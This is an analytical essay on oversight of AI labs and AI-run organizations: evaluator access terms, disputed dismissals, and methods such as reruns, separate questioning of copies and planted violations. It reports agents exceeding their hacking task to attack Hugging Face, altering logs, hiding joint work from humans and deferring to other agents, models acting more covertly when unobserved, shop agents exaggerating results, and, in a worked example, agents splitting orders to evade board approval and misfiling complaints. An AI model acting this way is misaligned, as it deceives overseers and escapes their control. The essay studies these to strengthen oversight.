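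Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot's researchers couldn't disclose this, but they had begun work in July, before OpenAI made these promises.

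Anthropic's distinction makes some sense, because a new firm may not recognize a trade secret. That would justify checking its first report or two for confidential information. Requiring approval of the whole text goes further, and it affects the firms least able to resist, because newcomers want to be invited back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

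Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed the same month includes independent evaluation but doesn't explain how it should work. For now, each evaluator has to negotiate these conditions separately.

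### Apollo's terms at OpenAI

Under the November agreement, Apollo can examine training code and data, intermediate versions of models and some records of how they learned. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that this access covers only the models, periods and questions Apollo has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold information for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because the information is technically difficult to supply.

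OpenAI agreed not to withhold information only because it is unfavourable. Like the American ban on classifying documents to hide embarrassment, this promise is hard to enforce because Apollo would have to prove OpenAI's motive. Apollo also has the right to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which it can do without proving motive.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI doesn't let it publish a claim on an employee's word alone. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team turned off a monitor for two weeks in August. If Apollo's access covers the monitoring records, it can look for the gap and publish what it finds. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the monitor was off. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

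The rule has advantages. The engineer may have been wrong, or may have meant a different monitor, and a formal statement gives readers something they can hold the company to. But a company will be least willing to confirm the facts that embarrass it most, and what readers learn from a refusal depends on how much Apollo can reveal about the question. They would learn much more from "OpenAI declined to confirm that its monitoring ran throughout August" than from "OpenAI declined to confirm one statement." If the engineer was mistaken, OpenAI could show Apollo the records instead, so a refusal to do either would be much stronger evidence that the engineer was right.

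Apollo may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. An employee who wants to describe a manager's misconduct is unlikely to do so on those terms. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

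Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI could fairly object to opening every message, since many concern employees' private lives or unrelated secrets. It could meet most of that objection by letting assessors search agreed channels and dates on its premises and take away only the messages that bear on their question.

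In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the agreements fall well short of this, and that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR's task is narrower than the one it proposed, as OpenAI acknowledged, but METR can set its own priorities within it. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

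The terms give OpenAI's own overseers more access than they give the public. According to Infobae, the board committee responsible for safety will have access to the full reports and can question the assessors directly. If the committee gets that access, the board could still correct the company when findings are redacted from the public version. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and the agreements, as reported, don't require a full report to go to a regulator.

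### The dismissal of three researchers

Before it announced these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" more than once, and that the violations were not limited to work with an outside group.

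All three dispute this. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to that inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. In a memo, the company denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns.

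OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Without those facts, outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced an ordinary rule or punished people for helping an evaluator. A company may dismiss an employee who passes on trade secrets without permission, even to a well-meaning nonprofit. It may also have lawful grounds for not discussing former staff in public, but it could still give Korbak its reasons in writing.

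Part of this dispute should be fairly easy to test. METR presumably still has many of the messages Korbak sent it, so a neutral reader could check OpenAI's accusation against records that OpenAI doesn't control. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, and its confidentiality agreements might prevent it from sharing the messages without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI could consent without making anything public. Calls and conversations may have left no record, and METR's messages would not resolve the accusation against Wang.

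Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators. Employees OpenAI has approved to talk to Apollo know that it dismissed the person who did a similar job with METR, but they don't know what he did wrong. SB 53 protects employees in safety roles who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the rule it applied, with examples of what staff may tell an evaluator, even if it never discusses the three cases.

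## Organizations run by AI agents

In an AI-run organization, AI agents (models that use software to carry out long tasks) make most operating decisions and keep most of the records. A few small ones already exist. An agent called Mona negotiated supplier contracts, hired staff and managed purchasing for a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs set up the café, told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses, including their hiring and supply chains. People still own these businesses, and eventually an owner will ask for a record that an agent says is confidential.

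### Which grounds survive

Trade secrets and customers' privacy justify the same limits on what overseers see whether AI agents or people run the organization. A rival can profit from a stolen recipe whoever manages the factory, and a patient's medical history is just as private when an agent files it. The need to protect model weights also justifies the same limits, but most AI-run firms will probably rent their models from a developer. Firms that do so have no weights to protect and can't cite them as a reason for hiding their own decisions.

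An AI agent has no illness or family life that its records could expose, so staff privacy protects only the people who work alongside it, who may need more protection than before. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists an incident at a San Francisco shop whose AI manager, Luna, lied, watched its workers and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. Workers at such a shop may reasonably object if the owners read everything Luna collected about them. But the workers should make that objection themselves, and Luna shouldn't make it for them when the records also show how Luna treated them.

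The usual argument from candour is that people speak more freely in private because what they say can't hurt their careers. Agents have no careers to lose, but the argument could still apply to them if they behave differently when someone is watching, and there is some evidence that they do. In Apollo Research's experiment, OpenAI's o3 took more covert actions when it wasn't considering that it might be in a test. In 2026 Anthropic stopped the record of Claude Mythos 5's attack on real systems at various points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. The model admitted the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

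The o3 result is a reason to watch agents more closely, while the Mythos 5 result suggests that an audience makes their statements less frank. An overseer can allow for both by reading an agent's reasoning and making sure that nobody punishes the agent for it, since punishment could teach the agent to write harmless-looking reasoning. During the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, many agents tried to alter the records of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest, though they aren't sure, that this is because OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If they are right, the need for candour justifies a rule about what happens after an overseer reads the logs, like the waiver of penalties for pilots who report their mistakes, but doesn't justify keeping the logs from her.

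### The agents behind the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and intended them to work alone. Each had to break into a program through one particular flaw, but the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. On 8 July one agent, stuck on an impossible task, posted a request for help in a software store that all the agents could reach. Within hours more than 50 agents were posting there, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

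The result resembled an organization that nobody had set up. Agents recognized owners for shared projects and let one another halt work. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the test was scored. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and one carried on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it.

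Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and it posted the idea on the message board. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed. But it had asked only other agents for permission, and no human knew it had asked.

The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered telling a human what was going on, and found between three and six. None of them told a human. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, or that they had no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Others took their concerns to the message board and treated it as a proper authority.

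Overseers of human organizations rely heavily on employees who report wrongdoing. Theranos's employees reported its failed quality checks, and the Social Security Administration's data chief reported what DOGE had done with the agency's records. Suppose 50 employees know about a fraud and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. Fifty copies of one AI model don't decide independently. If the model would report such a fraud 2% of the time and every copy acts alike, the chance stays at 2%. Copies do vary somewhat because their outputs are partly random, so the true figure would lie between 2% and 64%.

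Owners can replace some of this lost protection by giving agents a channel for reporting misconduct and testing it with staged cases. But agents may recognize the staging, and some will need explicit permission to use the channel, since Anthropic tells its Claude models not to report to outsiders without authorization. Owners can also talk to the remaining human staff. At a café in Stockholm, an AI agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. According to Andon Labs, as relayed by Willison (2026), the baristas put the agent's odd purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them.

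The July incident is only indirect evidence about AI-run firms. It was a test run in which impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They had no owners to report to, and nobody asked them for a file. METR (2026) rates incidents separately for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits, and for deceptiveness, which includes lying to users and erasing evidence. The agents plainly overreached, but the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to deceive people. Still, the incident shows that hundreds of agents can keep a joint project from humans for days even if none of them plans the secrecy.

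### What AI shop managers told their owners

Experiments with real shops are closer to a board's situation. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic told a Claude model that it owned a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop lost money. For the second phase, described in Anthropic's second report on the project (2025), the company gave the AI shopkeeper, Claudius, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash.

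Cash told Claudius that every financial decision needed approval. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but granted about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each refund or credit gave up the full price of an item. An owner who had asked only about discounts would have concluded that the new management was working.

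The agents also exaggerated to each other. After one long overnight exchange, Cash announced that the business had gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". The shop eventually had machines in only three cities on two continents. Anthropic thinks Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model, which is a good reason not to let one copy of a model vouch for another.

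Anthropic describes no case in which either agent refused to show its owners a record, and the agents had little to hide. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents' reports can be unreliable than that agents withhold information to protect themselves.

### Reasons that cost nothing to write

When an American court made government agencies justify each withheld passage separately, it also made exaggeration more work, because somebody had to write every justification. An AI agent can write 400 different, reasonable-sounding justifications in minutes. At 200 tokens each and an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would cost $2. A drifting organization is then about as likely as a sound one to give a well-written reason, so a monitor can learn almost nothing from one.

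Agents can also give reasons for conduct they have condemned. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent submitted malicious code labeled as temporary diagnostics.

Persuasive reasons can mislead AI monitors too. Anthropic tested whether monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the company's own incidents. They missed the worst one because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded them that the model was attacking a simulation. The separate monitors that Anthropic uses to block dangerous actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. An overseer could have one AI analyst read only what an agent did and another read the agent's reasons as well, then look into the cases where they disagree. To check a claim of confidentiality, she should look for evidence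 that didn't come from the agent, such as a signed contract or a supplier's answer on the telephone.

### More records than anyone can read

Many of the investigators' 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If they averaged two million, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need about 65 working years to finish them. After its own incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access reduced these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

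Agents also write many of the records, and some in the July incident altered theirs. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' set showed clear interest in altering records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained altered entries. Every alteration the investigators found was a small and obvious test. The investigators believe the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which never checked the transcripts. The investigators missed some alterations, so the true share is probably higher than 7%, and a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

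The investigators' AI analysts were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One summarized the case of the malicious code without making clear that the agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators had a second analyst review the case, it wrote that the first might have *overstated* the problem, since other agents had approved the code. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either analyst was lying, but they doubt they would have noticed a lie. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available.

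An overseer can estimate how many violations her analysts miss. Suppose she hides 20 known violations in the records and an analyst finds 18. Its success rate is about 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%, though real violations may be harder to find than planted ones. She can also compare analysts from two developers. Suppose one finds 30 real violations and the other finds 24, with 18 in common. The second analyst found 60% of the violations the first one found. If it also found 60% of all violations, there are 40. Together the analysts found 36, so about four are still missing. This estimate is too low if both analysts overlook the same kinds of violation, which is most likely when they run on the same model.

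### Complete logs

Human managers leave minutes and emails, but nobody records what they considered before deciding. An AI-run firm can record every step an agent takes and the reasoning it writes. These records help an overseer only if the agents cannot interfere with the recording system. In the July incident, agents often edited log files they could open, but this did not affect the transcripts the investigators read, because a separate system had recorded them.

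Even a complete log shows only what an agent wrote, and models don't write down everything that influences them. Logs may also have unintended gaps. Many of the July transcripts were missing a small part of the activity, partly because the agents' machines kept resetting.

### Rerunning a decision without the stated reason

If a finance director says he withheld a file because of a confidentiality clause, nobody can find out what he would have done without the clause. With an agent, a monitor can come close:

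1. She takes the saved record up to the moment before the agent refused.
2. She makes a copy and removes the clause from it, leaving everything else the same.
3. She runs the agent many times from each version.
4. She compares how often it refuses.

If an agent refuses as often without the clause, the clause probably wasn't the reason. Researchers already use similar tests. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deleted one document from an agent's search results and replayed the rest of the search, to attribute any change in the agent's behaviour to that document. *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a way to replace one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and check whether the final answer changes.

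Anthropic's reruns show how informative this can be. Mythos 5 went on attacking even with clearer signs that the internet was real, so its stated belief in a simulation apparently wasn't driving its behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 had assumed that it was allowed to attack a real company. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, which suggests that the assumption had affected its behaviour. A third model had stopped its attack once it realized that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns, so an overseer who knew only of the original run would have given it too much credit.

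Reruns have several limits. The monitor needs the same version of the model, and in the July incident OpenAI had locked that version away. An edited record never reproduces the original circumstances perfectly, and an agent may notice the edit or continue misconduct that began earlier in the record. Most importantly, a rerun tests only whether the agent meant what it said. The clause may justify limiting access even if the agent refused for a bad reason.

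### Questioning copies separately

A monitor can start several copies of an agent from the same saved moment and question each one separately, whereas human witnesses can agree on a story before anyone questions them. The monitor can also show a copy a single piece of evidence without the rest of the history. When Anthropic did this, copies of Mythos 5 judged that 79% of the outputs from the incident probably came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only 1% of its actions, though it could evidently tell the difference when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

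A monitor should question copies of Mythos 5 from around the time it committed to the attack as well as from the end of the run. Copies from soon after the decision acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of their answers, but this figure fell almost to zero later in the run.

Their answers are weak evidence on their own, because they depend on how she words the question. When Mythos 5 admitted that it might be doing harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back in only 7%. The same answer from 20 copies is no stronger evidence than the answer from one, because the copies share the same training and history. If she gets franker answers by promising that nobody will read them, she is lying, and the promise may stop working once models learn about the practice.

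### Three rules and the case against each

AI-run organizations are new enough that their owners can still decide how they will handle secrets. One sensible rule is to let agents propose restrictions but not enforce them. An agent that thinks a file is too sensitive for the board marks it, gives the reason, and asks a person to decide. The file stays closed for a set period, such as 48 hours, and then opens to the board unless that person has extended the restriction.

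The main argument against this rule is that the request may not come from the board. In Project Vend, a staff member persuaded Claudius, without proof, that colleagues had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job, and people had to take back control. An agent that can't refuse would hand its files to a convincing impostor. The 48 hours give a person time to check who is asking, but they also delay an honest board trying to stop a theft.

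The person may also approve whatever the agents propose without checking it. If they propose 200 restrictions a day, checking them at five minutes each would take her nearly 17 hours. The owners can limit how many restrictions may be in force at once, so that agents have to choose the ones that matter.

The owners should also give only humans the keys to the log store, the bank account and the controls that stop or replace an agent. In Project Vend, Claudius never had access to a payment system, so a human had to make every purchase. This rule fails if agents find other keys. In July, agents found working Hugging Face passwords on the open internet and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems. The people with the keys can also be dishonest. A manager could delete a log and blame the agents. Requiring two people, one from outside the firm, makes both problems less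 likely, but it would slow down a firm whose main advantage is speed. It therefore makes sense to require two people only for logs and large payments.

An agent may also believe that the board is captured, for instance because the chair owns a supplier. The agent should then be able to send its evidence to a second body, such as an auditor or regulator. While that body decides, the board keeps access to everything except the disputed records, which stay sealed and intact. The second body must consist of people, because agents in July were too ready to accept one another as an authority.

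Agents could use such complaints to delay an inspection, so the second body needs a deadline and should reject any complaint that doesn't name a payment, device or decision it can check. The second body may also be captured, or too busy to look. If every available authority is corrupt, agents following the rule will hand the records to corrupt people, as honest clerks did in many occupied countries. As with Anthropic's rule for Claude, this drawback seems worth accepting until people can verify an agent's judgement of its overseers.

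### A purchasing firm that refuses its board

Suppose an AI-run firm buys supplies for 60 hospitals. Its agents negotiate with suppliers, place orders and manage 12 people in a warehouse. A board of five people represents the hospitals and must approve any order above $50,000. The board asks for the prices the firm pays, the complaints its staff have made, and the agents' planning logs. The agents propose to withhold all three, citing trade secrets, staff privacy and candour. The board appoints an outside monitor with full access to the records.

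She starts with the prices. The agents say that the contracts contain a confidentiality clause and that suppliers would suffer if competitors learned their prices. Suppliers could be harmed this way, because one director also works for a glove manufacturer. But the clause forbids disclosure to third parties, and the firm's own directors aren't third parties. She phones two suppliers, who confirm that they don't object to the board seeing their prices. She decides that all five directors may read the prices, but only on the premises, and that the one who works for the glove manufacturer may not see the glove prices.

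She also reruns the agents' decision to withhold the prices, because one contract looks expensive.

| Version of the record | Refusals in 50 reruns |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 |
| Confidentiality clause removed | 45 |
| Clause kept, expensive contract given an ordinary price | 11 |

Removing the clause made no difference beyond what chance could explain, but changing the price of one contract made a large difference. The agents were apparently protecting themselves from a question about that contract. This doesn't affect her decision about the fifth director, whose conflict of interest would exist whatever the agents' motive, but it gives the board a reason to ask about the contract first.

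The staff complaints contain private information, including a worker's account of an injury. Removing names wouldn't help much, since anyone who knows the 12 workers could guess who wrote what. But many of the complaints are about the agents, so the agents shouldn't decide who reads them. The agents' register lists nine complaints. The reviewer telephones all 12 workers on a line the agents can't monitor and finds 14 complaints. The agents had filed the other five as maintenance requests, which could be an honest mistake. Ten workers agree to let the board read what they wrote, but the other two, who made three of the complaints, do not. The reviewer gives the board the full text of 11 complaints and one-line descriptions of the other three. From then on, a person keeps the register.

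The agents argue that they would plan less openly if the board could read the reasoning in their planning logs. She accepts only the narrow version of this argument and makes it a condition that nobody uses the logs to train the agents. The logs also contain the highest prices the agents would accept in current negotiations, which would help a supplier. Those figures stay hidden until each deal is closed, and the director from the glove manufacturer doesn't see plans for buying gloves. The board may read everything else in the logs.

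The logs contain 600 million tokens, so she has analysts from two developers search them, with known violations planted among the entries. She reads the 40 passages they flag and another 100 that she picks at random. Several passages describe splitting a large order in two. She checks this against the bank's records, which the agents can't edit, and finds 23 cases in which two payments, each just under $50,000, went to the same supplier on the same day.

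She then questions 20 copies of the purchasing agent as it was just before it split the first of these orders. Thirteen say the supplier could not deliver everything at once, and seven say board approval takes too long. The warehouse staff tell her that both halves of each order usually arrived on the same lorry. So the agents were probably avoiding the board's approval, which is drift even if the hospitals got their supplies sooner. The board can require its approval whenever a supplier's orders in one week total more than $50,000. It should also find out how long its approvals take, because the seven copies may have been right that they take too long.
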